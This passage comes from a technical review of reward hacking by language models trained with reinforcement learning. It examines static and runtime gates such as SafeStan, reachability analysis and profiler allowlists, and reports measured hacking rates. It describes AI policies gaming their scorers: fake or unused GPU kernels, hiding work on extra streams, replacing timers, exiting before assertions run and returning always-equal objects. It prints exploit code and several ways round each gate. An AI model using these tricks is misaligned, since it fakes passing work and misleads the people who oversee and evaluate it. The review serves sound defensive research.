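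However, the graph exists only after the program's Python code has run. SafePyMC is therefore not a purely static check, and the submitted code can interfere with it. Python lets running code replace almost any object in the same process. A program could build a valid coin model and then replace the PyMC function that turns the graph into a log-probability with one that adds 10 nats. The graph would still look normal. The program could also replace SafePyMC's own functions, so Karwowski and colleagues conclude that SafePyMC cannot be made complete. None of the catalogued exploits tampers with the library, but there was little need to while `pm.Potential` was available.

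The three rules also prohibit less than the safe language does. As stated, they don't limit how often a program observes the same data or stop it from reading the data before observing it. One program from the training runs calculates each flip's probability from the flip itself. It has no `pm.Potential` term and no custom density, and it observes the right data, so it appears to satisfy all three rules.

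### Honest uses of a banned term

Banning `pm.Potential` also rules out legitimate models. PyMC's documentation gives several legitimate uses, such as keeping a variable above zero, discouraging a large sum or defining an unusual prior. Most of these lower the total mass, so a policy that wrote them would usually lower its own reward. For instance, restricting a standard Gaussian variable to positive values this way halves the total mass.

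Another example in the documentation raises the mass. It uses `pm.Potential` to add a handwritten Gaussian log-density for three data points, and leaves out the constant $-\tfrac12\log 2\pi$. According to the documentation, an ordinary observed Gaussian would give the same result. That is true for estimating the model's parameters, but the missing constant adds 0.92 nats per data point to the log marginal likelihood, or 2.76 nats in total. A policy could unintentionally inflate its reward by copying this example. A human reviewer would probably see nothing wrong with the code, and simulating data from the model wouldn't reveal the problem, because PyMC ignores `pm.Potential` terms when it simulates data.

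### SafeStan and the source code

A Stan program cannot rewrite the software that runs it. Stan is a separate language with a fixed set of blocks and statements, and a compiler translates the program before inference starts. Everything that a program adds to the log-likelihood is therefore visible in its source, and a checker can examine every statement that does so. Here is the coin model in Stan:

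```stan
data {
  array[3] int<lower=0, upper=1> y;
}
parameters {
  real<lower=0, upper=1> bias;
}
model {
  bias ~ uniform(0, 1);
  y ~ bernoulli(bias);
}
```

Each `~` statement adds a log-density to the running total. The first gives the bias a prior distribution, and the second adds the log-likelihood of the flips. Stan also has `target +=`, which adds a number directly. The *increment log prob* page of Stan's manual says that the number can come from any expression and that a programmer can write a whole model this way.

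SafeStan is a prototype that adds restrictions to Stan's compiler. Whoever runs the training names the data that the model should predict, and SafeStan treats those variables as protected. Its main rules are these:

- A program cannot use `target +=` or related constructs that read, change or cut off the running total.
- Each protected variable must appear exactly once on the left of a `~`, and the program cannot use it before then.
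- Only Stan's built-in distributions may appear on the right of a `~`.
- Each parameter must have exactly one `~` statement, and the program cannot use the parameter in the model block before it.
- None of these statements may appear inside a loop. A program may place them in a conditional only if both branches have the same effect on the protected data and the parameters.

The rules for data and conditionals closely follow the typing rules. The rule for parameters has no direct equivalent among them, because `sample` in the safe language draws a value without adding anything to the total, whereas a prior in Stan is also a score. A program that gives a parameter the same Gaussian prior twice, with a standard deviation of 0.1, multiplies its total mass by 2.82, as observing a data point twice did earlier. A program that gives an unbounded parameter no prior has infinite total mass.

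Stan's compiler can already warn about some of these problems. The user guide chapter *Pedantic mode* lists optional warnings for a parameter with more than one `~` and for a parameter with no prior or several. These are only warnings, and the chapter cautions that they may be false positives. An older manual page, *Parameters with zero or multiple priors*, explains that the compiler also cannot distinguish data that the model predicts from data used for other purposes, such as sizes and settings. SafeStan gets this information from its user.

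A program that satisfies every SafeStan rule can still get an inflated likelihood if the scorer uses Stan's default settings. These drop constants from the log-density of a `~` statement because the constants don't affect parameter estimates. For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, dropping them adds 0.92 nats per data point, the same error as in the PyMC example. Karwowski and colleagues switched this behaviour off when they trained a policy to write Stan directly.

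### Tests on programs from training

Karwowski and colleagues first tested SafePyMC on one honest coin model and 20 high-reward exploits selected from the training runs. SafePyMC accepted the honest model and rejected all 20 exploits.

This shows that the checker works as designed but is weak evidence about what it would miss. The exploits all relied on `pm.Potential`, which the first rule bans, so a plain text search would probably have caught them too. The 20 exploits were the most rewarding programs from runs in which one kind of exploit dominated. Even if they had been a random sample of all exploits, the result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. The single accepted program is almost no evidence about the rate of false rejections.

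A second test covered 37,339 valid programs from several training runs. SafePyMC processed them all without errors and rejected all 116 that had a positive reward. The audit described earlier covered 108 of these 116. Between 80% and 100% of the 108 were hacks, depending on how many of the 22 unresolved cases were hacks.

These numbers don't give an error rate either. The 116 leave out hacks with negative rewards, like the $\log(d+1)$ program. SafePyMC must also have rejected many other programs, and the published figures don't show how many of those rejections were correct. In the two main runs, 1,410 valid programs contained `pm.Potential` and only 106 of them had a positive reward, so SafePyMC's first rule excludes about 1,300 programs with a reward of zero or less. Some of the `pm.Potential` terms in those programs probably inflated a low score, and others may have been harmless attempts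 at a constraint or a prior.

### A gate based on SafeStan in training

The tests so far used programs that a policy had written without any gate. A harder test is to penalise rejected programs during training and see whether the policy finds a way around the check. Karwowski and colleagues tried this with a gate based on SafeStan's rules. The policy still wrote PyMC, so the training system had to translate each program into Stan.

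The gate flagged eight of 4,800 programs, mostly because they appeared to add arbitrary terms to the log-likelihood. In the main runs, which had no gate, about 4% of valid programs contained `pm.Potential`. At that rate, nearly 200 of the 4,800 would contain it. Either the policy wrote far fewer such programs this time or the gate missed most of them. Either way, the gate was not tested against a policy that was hacking persistently.

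### A language model as the gate

In a separate run, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, replaced the checker. It read each program and classified it as honest or a likelihood hack. It flagged five of the 9,600 programs as hacks.

The judge, GPT-5.2, flagged one program that the exact calculation missed. The program contained the term $\log(1+e^{-dn})$, which equals 0.049 nats when $d$ is 3 and $n$ is 1. The exact calculation covers all eight possible results but ignores deviations of up to 0.05. GPT-5.2 identified from the code that the term had no statistical purpose. SafePyMC would also reject the program, because the term is a `pm.Potential`.

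Nobody knows how many hacks the judge missed among the other programs, but there is some independent evidence about the same model, GPT-5.2, on a different task. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) built a test set of 517 synthetic transcripts of coding agents at work, 249 of them honest, and had software engineers verify them. GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it compared several at once. These are macro F1 scores, which average a score for hacked transcripts and a score for honest ones, each lowered by missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 50% on an even split.

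Those transcripts average 26 turns, and Deshpande and colleagues designed the hacks to be subtle, so the judge probably does better on a short PyMC program with one specific flaw to look for. Still, the improvement from comparing transcripts suggests that the judge could read several programs together instead of labelling each one individually, as it did in the likelihood run. This would be an easy change because GRPO already produces a group of programs for every prompt.

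### Gated and ungated runs compared

Karwowski and colleagues also applied the exact calculation to samples from nine selected three-flip runs, six without a gate and three with a gate. The right-hand column gives the highest true rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence, assuming each program is an independent observation.

| Runs | Programs sampled | Not normalised | Highest compatible rate |
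|---|---|---|---|
| Six without a gate | 961 | 11 (1.1%) | 1.9% |
| With the LLM judge | 420 | 0 | 0.7% |
| With the SafeStan-based gate | 218 | 0 | 1.4% |

If the gates made no difference, the chance that all 11 flagged programs would come from the ungated runs would be about 0.4%, which looks like good evidence for the gates taken together. For the SafeStan-based gate alone, the same calculation gives about 10%, so its 218 programs could easily have contained no hacks by chance.

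Even the 0.4% is too favourable, because programs from one run are not independent: they come from the same policy, which tends to produce similar programs. In the extreme case where all 11 came from a single run, the chance that it was one of the six ungated runs is two in three. A handful of penalties is also unlikely to have removed the behaviour from the policy. More likely, hacks were rare in all nine runs and the gated runs happened to produce fewer.

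According to the published paper's abstract, SafeStan "suppresses LH [likelihood hacking] under optimisation pressure". These results don't establish that, because there was very little hacking for the gate to suppress.

### Writing Stan directly

The regression experiment avoided translation altogether, since the policy wrote Stan code that SafeStan could check as it was. It also used a different reward. The program received eight training points, and the scorer measured how well it predicted eight held-out points, one at a time:

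$$R=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\Big[\log Z\big(\text{train}+(x_i,y_i)\big)-\log Z(\text{train})\Big]$$

This formula already blocks the simplest exploit, in which a program adds a constant, such as 9.21 nats, to its total. The constant appears in both terms and cancels. But a bonus that grows with the number of data points does not cancel, because the first term includes one more point than the second. The squared-error program that received 1,841.57 used such a bonus. Other programs multiplied the log-density by a large negative number or scored the data a second time with a weight that depended on the slope.

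Every exploit listed from this run used `target +=`, so SafeStan would reject all of them at compile time. But the experiment doesn't show how a policy would respond to those rejections, because the training settings penalized code that failed to compile or departed from the required interface and had no penalty for breaking SafeStan's rules.

The run also provides an example of a false rejection. One of the sample programs in the prompts predicts $y$ from $x$ but gives the slope no prior, which SafeStan forbids. The omission is harmless under this reward because the scorer averages over a fixed, bounded range of slopes, and any constant from the missing prior cancels in the formula.

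### How many real models fit the rules

To estimate how restrictive SafeStan is, Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 different Stan models from public sources. They asked a language model to rewrite each one for SafeStan and label it as compatible unchanged, compatible after minor edits, or incompatible. To verify the compatible ones, they ran each original in Stan and its rewritten version in SafeStan, then compared the results.

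| Source | Models | Unchanged | Minor edits | Incompatible | Compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stan example models | 538 | 82 | 202 | 254 | 53% |
| Michael Betancourt's case studies | 302 | 183 | 82 | 37 | 88% |
| PosteriorDB | 147 | 14 | 58 | 75 | 49% |
| ForestDB | 101 | 20 | 37 | 44 | 56% |
| StanCon talks | 61 | 7 | 25 | 29 | 52% |
| *Bayesian Data Analysis* demos | 14 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 79% |
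| Total | 1,163 | 315 | 406 | 442 | 62% |

Without Betancourt's case studies, the compatible share falls from 62% to 53%. But some of the 442 models counted as incompatible may have a valid rewrite that the language model failed to find, since the comparison of results covered only successful rewrites.

The largest group of incompatible models, 164 in total, used flat priors, which give every value of an unbounded parameter the same density. SafeStan correctly rejects these because a model with such a prior has no valid marginal likelihood. Another 40 needed a mixture of distributions. Stan has no built-in mixture, so programmers usually write one with `target +=`, but the safe language includes mixtures and SafeStan could add them too. Replacing the flat priors with proper ones and adding a mixture operator would raise the number of compatible models to a projected 925, or 79.5%.

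Adding mixtures would leave the models unchanged, but replacing a flat prior changes them because someone has to choose the new prior's width. When the data determine a parameter well, a prior ten times wider lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 2.3 nats. That matters little to a statistician who only wants the parameter's value, but it directly changes a policy's reward during training.

The remaining fifth of the models includes many standard methods, such as hidden Markov models, survival analysis with incomplete records, and models that estimate animal populations from repeated captures. Many of these are proper probability models, but SafeStan rejects them because it cannot verify their hand-calculated likelihoods. An engineer could add the most useful ones as built-in distributions, but each addition would enlarge the trusted base.

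Some of the minor edits would also be unsafe in training. SafeStan does not let a program read protected data before observing it, so a model that first calculates the average of $y$ breaks the rules. An example in the language model's instructions gets around this by supplying a second, unprotected copy of $y$ as ordinary input. This preserves an honest statistician's model exactly, but a policy could read the copy and predict $y$ perfectly.

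## GPU kernels: from banned words to reachability analysis

A GPU kernel is a small program that a graphics processor runs on thousands of threads at once. Most machine learning engineers never write one, because the Python library PyTorch supplies ready-made kernels for operations such as matrix multiplication. A custom kernel can still be faster. If a model applies several operations in a row, PyTorch typically launches a separate kernel for each and moves the intermediate results through the GPU's main memory between them. A fused kernel combines the operations and avoids most of that memory traffic.

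In the training task, the policy receives a PyTorch program, called the reference, and writes a replacement that should give the same output in less time. KernelBench, a public benchmark, contains 250 such tasks, ranging from single operations to whole neural networks. The policy writes its kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++, or in Triton, which resembles Python. The scorer compiles the replacement, compares its output with the reference's output on random inputs, and times it.

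SafeStan could work from source code alone because a Stan program has only a few ways to affect its score. A kernel submission has many more ways, because the Python class around the kernel can call anything in PyTorch, including the operation the policy is supposed to replace.

### What a copy of the reference earns

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used reinforcement learning to train QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, to write CUDA kernels. An incorrect kernel scored zero, and a correct one scored

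$$S = 0.3+\frac{T_{\text{baseline}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}$$

where the fraction is the speedup over PyTorch. A submission that just calls PyTorch is correct and exactly as fast as PyTorch, so it scores 1.3. An honest kernel that gives the right answer at half the speed scores 0.8.

Honest kernels were also rare before training, when only 11% of QwQ-32B's attempts produced a correct kernel, even with eight rounds of revision each. If one of 16 responses copies the reference and the other 15 fail, GRPO that divides by the standard deviation gives the copy an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or 3.87, whatever its score. Baronio and colleagues often saw this kind of hacking with a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and switched to QwQ-32B partly because a more capable model would find honest solutions more often.

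QwQ-32B still hacked on some tasks. When a task combined a slow operation, such as a convolution, with several fast ones, the policy fused the fast ones and left the slow one to PyTorch.

### Banned words

The *Kevin* paper (July 2025) describes a gate that gives zero reward to any submission containing certain text. The first two columns of the table come from the paper. The other two are an analysis of what such bans would do if the gate matched the text literally.

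| Banned text | Exploit it targets | Honest code it would refuse | The same exploit without the banned text |
|---|---|---|---|
| `torch.nn`, `torch.nn.functional` | Calling PyTorch's own operation | `torch.nn.Module`, the usual base class for a PyTorch model | `torch.relu(x)` |
| `try`, `except` | Attempting a broken CUDA kernel, then falling back on PyTorch | Retrying with a smaller block of threads when the GPU runs out of resources | `contextlib.suppress(Exception)`, which also ignores errors |
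| `pass` | Inheriting the reference's code through an empty subclass | A comment that mentions the "forward pass" | A subclass containing only a docstring |

Literal matching would reject much legitimate code. The prompt in *Kevin* allows the policy to use `torch.nn` for parameters, containers and initialisation, and its example solution imports `torch.nn`. The paper's showcase kernel, which ran a 3D convolution and three other operations 1.93 times as fast as PyTorch, uses `torch.nn.Module`, `torch.nn.Parameter` and `torch.nn.init`. The real check must have made exceptions for these, although the paper describes none. The reference program for the same task has a docstring beginning "Forward pass", so a policy that copied the docstring could lose its reward for the word "pass". If the check also matched parts of words, `try` would rule out a variable named `entry`.

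Parsing the code first would remove some of these errors. In a syntax tree, a `pass` statement is a different kind of node from a comment or a string, and a rule could permit `torch.nn.Parameter` while refusing `torch.nn.ReLU`. Such a rule would still be a denylist, so rewrites like those in the last column could evade it. CUDA submissions are harder to check because their C++ code sits inside a Python string. That string could call `torch::relu(x)` through PyTorch's C++ interface, and a Python parser would treat the call as text.

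Baronio and colleagues later tightened the check to reject any code that used PyTorch's functional operators, to stop the policy from leaving convolutions unfused. They do not report how many submissions any of the bans rejected, or the results of an otherwise identical run without the bans.

A rule can also require a word. AutoTriton, an earlier model trained to write Triton, received no reward for code without `@triton.jit`, the marker that turns a Python function into a GPU kernel. *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the released model on KernelBench's single-operation tasks and found hacking in about 10% of cases. Some programs defined a kernel with the required marker but never called it.

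### Following names from the entry point

Makora, a company that develops kernel-writing agents, used a check aimed at exactly that exploit. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe how the company trained OpenAI's GPT-5 to write Triton. Their gate asks whether the program's entry point, the class that the scorer runs, leads to a custom kernel. A short submission shows how it works:

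```python
@triton.jit
def relu_kernel(x_ptr, out_ptr, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    ...

def fast_relu(x):
    out = torch.empty_like(x)
    blocks = triton.cdiv(x.numel(), 1024)
    relu_kernel[(blocks,)](x, out, x.numel(), 1024)
    return out

class ModelNew(torch.nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return fast_relu(x)
```

The analysis has three steps.

1. It parses the code and lists the kernels. In Triton these are the functions marked `@triton.jit`, and in CUDA they are the functions that the program registers through PyTorch's `load_inline`. Here the list contains only `relu_kernel`.
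2. It starts at `ModelNew` and collects every name that appears there. One of them, `fast_relu`, is a function defined at the top level of the file, so the analysis explores its body and finds `relu_kernel`. It then explores that body too. It stops when no unexplored function or class remains, a state called a fixpoint.
3. It checks whether any kernel from the list is among the collected names. If none is, the reward is zero.

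The search always ends because a file has a finite number of definitions and the analysis explores each one only once. It can always give an answer because it only checks which names occur in which definitions. Whether a kernel will run depends on the program's behaviour, so by Rice's theorem no checker can always determine it correctly.

Tehrani and colleagues write that the analysis requires a kernel that is "actually launched during evaluation". But the steps they describe show only that the program mentions a kernel in code that the entry point refers to, and a program can mention a kernel without launching it.

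### The six exploits under the algorithm

The same paper lists six types of exploit that the company observed. It states that the analysis prevents programs from using PyTorch's operators in place of a custom kernel and from failing to define a kernel. It does not give a verdict for each type, so the verdicts in the last column come from applying the published steps to the paper's examples.

| Exploit | What the example does | Reachability analysis |
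|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls PyTorch's LSTM, a standard neural network layer, and no custom kernel | Must catch it |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a custom kernel and never refers to it | Must catch it |
| Identity kernel | Computes the answer in PyTorch, then runs a kernel that copies it | Passes it |
| No-op kernel | Runs kernels that add zero or multiply by one | Passes it |
| Unused output | Runs a real kernel and discards the result | Passes it |
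| Ghost optimisation | Puts the kernel in a branch that never executes | Passes it |

The ghost optimisation shows most clearly why following names is not enough. In the paper's example, the program returns PyTorch's result if `self._ext` is `None`, which it always is. The other branch calls `triton_attention_optimized` but never runs. The analysis collects names from both branches, so it counts the kernel as reachable.

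A policy can therefore easily turn an exploit that the gate catches into one that it passes. If a program has a forgotten kernel, the policy only has to mention the kernel once more, in a branch that never runs. The analysis would then accept the program, and its output and running time would barely change.

The reward encourages leaving the work to PyTorch. For a correct kernel, Tehrani and colleagues take 1 plus the speedup over PyTorch's compiler, subtract 1.8, and apply the logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Even an extremely slow correct program earns about 0.31. A program that leaves the work to PyTorch and matches the compiler's speed earns 0.55. After training, the policy's correct kernels ran at 0.81 times the compiler's speed on average, and a kernel at that speed earns 0.50.

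More elaborate static analyses could catch some of the remaining examples. Compilers already check for results that a program never uses, and this check would expose the discarded output. The policy could then evade it by multiplying the output by zero and adding the product to the answer. An analysis that required a custom kernel on every branch would reject the ghost optimisation, but it would also reject a legitimate program that uses its kernel on a GPU and falls back on PyTorch when the input is in CPU memory.

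The published analysis can also reject legitimate programs, because it follows names only to functions and classes. For example, a legitimate program might store two kernels in a top-level dictionary, one for 16-bit and one for 32-bit numbers, and look up the right one when it runs. The entry point mentions only the dictionary, so the analysis as described would never find the kernels inside it.

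To catch exploits that passed the reachability analysis, Makora had GPT-5 read each remaining program, using a prompt that listed the known types of hacking and included a label for unfamiliar ones. An LLM judge can recognise that adding zero is pointless, which no list of reachable names can reveal. But the policy was also a version of GPT-5, so the two may have had similar blind spots.

The paper reports that training raised the share of correct kernels from 43.7% to 77.0%. It does not report how many programs either gate rejected, and it does not include a run without the reachability analysis for comparison, so that check's separate effect is unknown.

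### Checking what ran

An alternative is to run the program and record which kernels it launches. Liu and colleagues built a training environment, KernelGym, that modifies Triton's launch mechanism to log every kernel the GPU executes. A program that executes no Triton kernel counts as incorrect.

KernelGym runs each program twice, once in PyTorch's training mode and once in its evaluation mode, because of an earlier exploit. Some layers behave differently in the two modes. A submission for layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step, defined a kernel without calling it and skipped the real computation in training mode, which was the default during timing. KernelGym now rejects a program that executes no Triton kernel "in either mode". If this means that one launch in one mode is enough, a program could still skip its kernel in the mode that the timer uses.

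This test would catch the ghost optimisation, the baseline kernel and the forgotten kernel, because no custom kernel runs in any of them. It would miss the identity kernel, the no-op kernel and the unused output, where a custom kernel runs but contributes nothing.

Unlike Makora, Liu and colleagues compared training with and without their check. An 8-billion-parameter model trained without it stopped improving after about 50 steps, on an evaluation that still applied the check, while the same model trained with it kept improving for much longer. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the hacking rate on KernelBench's multi-operation tasks fell from about 20% to about 3% over training. On single-operation tasks it ended at 1.7%, compared with 10% for AutoTriton. These rates presumably count only the hacks that the check can detect, so a policy that had switched to identity kernels would still have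 a low hacking rate.

Even without hacking, a kernel can contribute almost nothing. In one of their examples, the policy wrote a kernel for a simple sum and left everything else to PyTorch. The kernel accounted for 0.014% of the program's GPU time. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimisation, and they added a term to the reward to discourage it:

$$R = 1+\text{speedup}+\frac{T_{\text{generated}}}{T_{\text{total}}}$$

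The last term is the share of GPU time spent in the policy's own kernels. An incorrect program still gets zero. They also filtered training samples by this share, dropping all below 30% and keeping all above 40%.

A short calculation suggests that a wasteful kernel could satisfy both measures. Suppose a program calls PyTorch for the real work, which takes 1 millisecond, and then runs a pointless kernel for $t$ milliseconds. Its speedup is $1/(1+t)$ and its share is $t/(1+t)$, which add up to 1 for any $t$. A pointless kernel that ran for 0.67 milliseconds would reach the 40% share. Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup term prevents inefficient code from winning, because the share can never exceed 1, but this kind of padding raises the share by as much as it lowers the speedup, apart from small overheads.

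### Checking who did the work

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MusaCoder*, looked instead for work that PyTorch had done. They trained models to write kernels for GPUs made by NVIDIA and by their own company, Moore Threads. PyTorch's basic operations belong to an internal library called ATen, and a profiler can list every ATen operation that a program invokes while it runs. The scorer compares that list with an allowlist of harmless operations, such as creating a tensor (an array of numbers), copying memory or changing a tensor's shape. A program fails if it invokes any other ATen operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution. Static rules check the source code for the same fallbacks to PyTorch.

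All six of Makora's exploit types appear to leave the real computation to PyTorch, so this check should catch them all. The profiler records the operations that actually execute, however many pointless kernels the program adds and whether or not the code that calls PyTorch sits behind a condition. However, a program could call a vendor's library, such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS, directly from its C++ code. That call would leave no ATen record, so only the static rules could find it.

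The drawback of the *MusaCoder* gate is its stricter definition of an honest solution. NVIDIA's own convolution routines are extremely fast, and Liu and colleagues found that their models could not match them in Triton. In their best example of fusion, the policy's kernels took up 86.15% of the GPU time and a convolution remained in PyTorch. An engineer would probably accept that program, but the gate would reject it. That makes sense for teaching a model to write complete kernels, but less so if the purpose is fast software.

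The size of the penalty also matters. Cheng and colleagues write that a fallback receives zero reward, but their formula gives it −1. An honest kernel that passes some tests and fails others scores between −0.5 and 0. A fallback scoring −1 would rank below every such kernel, but one scoring zero would outrank them all, giving the policy an incentive to cheat rather than make an imperfect attempt.

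### Exploits against the clock

A program can write a real kernel, run it, use its output, and still cheat by making the timer record too short a time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, discovered this when their policy reached an average speedup of 18 on KernelBench. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at the same time, but KernelBench timed only the main stream. The policy had learned to run the computation on additional streams it created, so the main stream finished almost immediately. Of the 250 programs, 82 used this trick. Li and colleagues fixed the timer by making it wait for every stream to finish. Their final model has an average speedup of 3.12 and a median of 1.42.

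Three other exploits turned up in the same project:

- **Lazy evaluation.** The program returns an object that looks like a tensor but contains no result. The computation happens later, when the scorer compares the output with the reference, and by then the clock has stopped. Users on GitHub found this one. The repaired scorer requires an ordinary tensor with allocated memory.
- **Result caching.** The program stores each output under the memory address of its input. When a new input happens to occupy the same address, it returns the old output. This should fail the correctness test, but occasionally the old answer was close enough to pass.
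- **Changed settings.** The program reduces the batch size or another dimension of the task, so that there is less to compute.

Reachability analysis would accept a program that used any of these tricks, as long as the entry point mentioned a kernel. Banning the relevant words would catch some of them but would also reject honest code. For instance, the caching exploit reads an address with `data_ptr`, but so does the example of honest CUDA code in the *Kevin* prompt, because a kernel needs the address of its data.

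Whether using extra streams amounts to cheating depends on the timer. KernelBench's original timer did not count work done on them, but with the repaired timer, the same program gets credit only for time it actually saves. These cases could not be distinguished by inspecting the submission alone, and repairing the timer removed the problem without rejecting any program.

### NVIDIA's mixture of defences

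Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, describe an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 kernel tasks that combines many of these defences. To produce strong baselines, they had teams of AI agents optimise every task. The benchmark's checks flagged 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5%, as reward hacking. The four most common types were these:

| Exploit | Submissions flagged | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
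| Computing in lower precision and converting the result back | 259 (6.4%) | Tighter limits on numerical error |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 (3.3%) | Comparing the functions' memory addresses before and after the run |
| Hiding work on extra streams | 100 (2.5%) | A ban on extra streams |
| Returning stored results | 67 (1.6%) | Fresh copies of the inputs at shifting addresses, and an LLM judge |

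SafePyMC is in principle vulnerable to the kind of attack in the second row. None of the catalogued likelihood hacks used it, but agents writing kernels used it 134 times. The launch log in KernelGym and the profiler in *MusaCoder* could be vulnerable in the same way, unless they run where the submission cannot reach them.

Most of the defences in *SOL-ExecBench* work while the program runs. The scorer counts threads, accepts only ordinary tensors and clears the GPU's cache before each timed run. For patterns that are hard to test for, such as disguised caching or unauthorised file access, an LLM judge reads the source code before execution. Lin and colleagues call this static analysis, and it is static in that the judge doesn't run the program. But the judge has no fixed rules, so it can't guarantee anything about any class of programs. Lin and colleagues also don't report what the judge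 caught separately from what the other checks caught.

Some submissions contained compiled machine code, encoded as a long text string, which the program decoded and loaded when it ran. Parsing yields only a string constant, so neither a syntax rule nor a judge reading the source can determine what the code does. A gate could reject every program that loads machine code this way, which would be a reasonable restriction for a task that asks for source code.

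Another exploit is hard to spot in the code because each of its lines could appear in a legitimate program. CUDA lets a program record a sequence of GPU operations as a graph and replay it with little overhead. In one submission, the kernel ran on a different stream from the one being recorded, so the recorded graph was empty. The first pass still computed the correct answer and filled the output, which passed the correctness test, but the timed replays did nothing.

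Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the conservative ban on extra streams may prevent submissions from reproducing what PyTorch's compiler does, since the compiler can use several streams. They accept this because large language model kernels usually gain little from extra streams.

As another safeguard, the benchmark uses software to estimate the shortest time in which the GPU could do each task, based on the number of arithmetic operations and the amount of data to move. This estimate depends on neither the program's source nor the timer. One example task has a limit of 0.06 milliseconds. A reviewer checks any program that appears to beat its limit. Not all such programs are cheating, because the estimate considers only the sizes of the tensors, and a legitimate kernel may save time by exploiting repeated values. This check also misses cheating programs that stay slower than the limit.

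### Kernels that pass and are still wrong

The correctness tests, not these gates, check whether a kernel computes the right function, and a broken kernel can pass those tests.

Tests usually compare outputs within a tolerance. The scorer that Tehrani and colleagues describe requires every number in the output to be within 0.001 of the reference. When a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities, is applied to 10,000 inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, every output is between about 0.00006 and 0.00016. A kernel that ignores its input and writes only zeros would therefore pass. It would also pass the reachability analysis, the launch test and the search for fallbacks, because the entry point leads to the kernel, the kernel runs, and PyTorch does none of the work.

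Some benchmark designers have dealt with this case. Tehrani and colleagues removed evaluation tasks that a program could solve by filling the output with a constant, and Lin and colleagues reject outputs that are all zero when the reference output is not. Catching a kernel that wrote 0.0001 everywhere would require a different rule, or a tolerance that depends on the size of the numbers.

The test harness can also contain errors. Baronio and colleagues found that KernelBench ran the reference first and then let the submitted kernel reuse the same memory for its output. That memory still held the correct answer, so a kernel that computed only part of the result would pass. They fixed this by running the submission first.

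Another weakness is that each KernelBench task fixes the size of its inputs. The example kernel in the *Kevin* prompt adds two arrays using blocks of 256 threads, and each thread checks that its position is inside the array before it writes. If a policy deletes that check, the kernel still works for an array of 1,024 numbers, which needs exactly four blocks. An array of 1,000 numbers also needs four blocks, so the last 24 threads write past the end of the array. This may corrupt data elsewhere in the program or crash it.

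More random tests on arrays of the same size would not reveal this error. Li and colleagues thought the five random inputs used in earlier work were too few and used 1,000 instead, which makes it much harder for a cached answer to pass by luck. But if all 1,000 arrays have 1,024 elements, the kernel without the check passes every time.

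## Python programs under unit tests: syntax checks in a dynamic language

A checker for GPU kernels can look for a custom kernel, which every honest submission must contain. Most Python tasks have no such requirement. The policy writes a function, and a test runner such as pytest calls it on known inputs and asserts that each result equals the expected output. The function and the assertions usually run in the same process, so a submission can interfere with the assertions.

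Researchers have documented three ways of doing this in detail, partly because the UK AI Security Institute released a training environment that permits them. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, built on an earlier Anthropic experiment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, then compared OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B before and after 360 steps of reinforcement learning in that environment. The prompt described all three exploits and told the model not to use them. Five of 1,995 responses contained an exploit before training, and text-matching rules flagged 970 after training.

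Models can learn to hack without hints in the prompt. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first trained four open-weight models on synthetic documents about how testing environments work, to imitate what a model might pick up from ordinary documentation. They then applied GRPO with a prompt that did not mention hacking, and all four models learned to hack.

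### Leaving before the assertions run

The shortest exploit ends the process as soon as the test calls the function:

```python
import os

def solution(inp):
    os._exit(0)
```

The `sys.exit(0)` exploit described at the start would fail here, because `sys.exit` raises an exception and pytest catches it. `os._exit` ends the process through the operating system, so pytest cannot catch it, and a scorer that checks only the exit status records a success. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B in an environment with a weaker scorer, where `sys.exit(0)` was enough. They deliberately made the test cases wrong so that an honest solution would fail, and the runs that learned to hack did so in nearly 100% of attempts by the end of 24 training steps.

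A denylist check can easily catch `os._exit` in a syntax tree, but Python has other ways to end a process with status 0. `os.execv` replaces the running process with a different program, and if that program finishes normally, the scorer again records a success.

A type checker does not help. MyPy, a widely used static type checker for Python, accepts the exploit even if the function's declared return type is a string. Python's type definitions mark `os._exit` as a call that never returns, and a function that never returns cannot return a value of the wrong type.

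Running the submission in a separate process solves the problem. The parent process sends an input and waits for an answer, and if the child exits early, no answer arrives. Hu and colleagues built a strict evaluator that works this way and treats a missing answer as a failure.

### Returning an object that equals everything

Python lets a class define what `==` means for its objects, which makes a second exploit possible:

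```python
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def solution(inp):
    return AlwaysEqual()
```

To evaluate `solution(inp) == expected`, Python calls the `__eq__` method of the object that `solution` returns, and that method returns `True` whatever the expected output is. Reversing the comparison makes no difference, because a string has no rule for comparing itself with an unfamiliar object, so Python falls back on the object's own method.

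The rules that Ustaomeroglu and Qu used to label responses search for an `__eq__` method that returns `True`, so they would miss one that returns `1 == 1`. The policy doesn't need to define a class at all, because Python's standard library includes `unittest.mock.ANY`, a testing object that compares equal to everything. A stricter rule could reject every definition of `__eq__`, but it would also reject legitimate programs, such as one with a class for grid positions that are equal when their coordinates match.

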